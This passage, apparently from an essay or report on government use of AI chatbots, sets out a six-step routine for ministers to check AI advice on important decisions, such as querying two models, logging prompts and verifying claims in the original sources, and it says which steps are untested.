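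Helming and Marsh warn that a checker may approve the work without really reviewing it, or may not know enough to judge it. They advise offices to treat similar conclusions from several chatbot users as a sign of shared influence rather than consensus, which fits the evidence on shared errors. The guidelines are based on research into how chatbots answer and how people use them, not on a trial in a ministry. A record of prompts can't show an option that neither the official nor the chatbot thought of.

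### A routine for a minister

For a decision that is important and hard to reverse, a minister could combine these safeguards as follows.

1. Before anyone consults an AI, she or an official writes down the options, a provisional view and the checks they will make whatever the AI says. Independent judgements improved average accuracy in Berger and colleagues' comparison, which used cases with known answers. Fixing the checks in advance follows from Chen and colleagues' model, but it is untested.
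2. An official puts the question to two models in new sessions, leaving out the minister's name, party and opinion. He chooses models that made different mistakes on past questions from the ministry's own work. Researchers have measured shared errors, but the benefit of choosing models this way for policy advice is untested.
3. The minister reads where the models disagree and treats agreement as little more than one opinion.
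4. She asks for one critique of the leading option from a person or model that knows the subject better than she does, and an official verifies its main claims in the original sources. Experiments support this for programming and logic problems. It is untested for policy.
5. Now and then she also asks someone outside the office, without telling her advisers when. This rests on a model and on Roosevelt's example, and it could make honest advice less useful.
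6. The office keeps the prompts, the answers and a note of what changed, and a second official reviews them. It also takes some decisions without AI so that staff keep the skill. The effect of both habits on ministers' decisions is untested.

The full routine would take too long for most of a minister's work. For everyday matters, an official could follow only the second and sixth steps and bring her just the cases where the models disagree. This would miss errors the models share, so he should also bring her a few randomly chosen cases where they agree.
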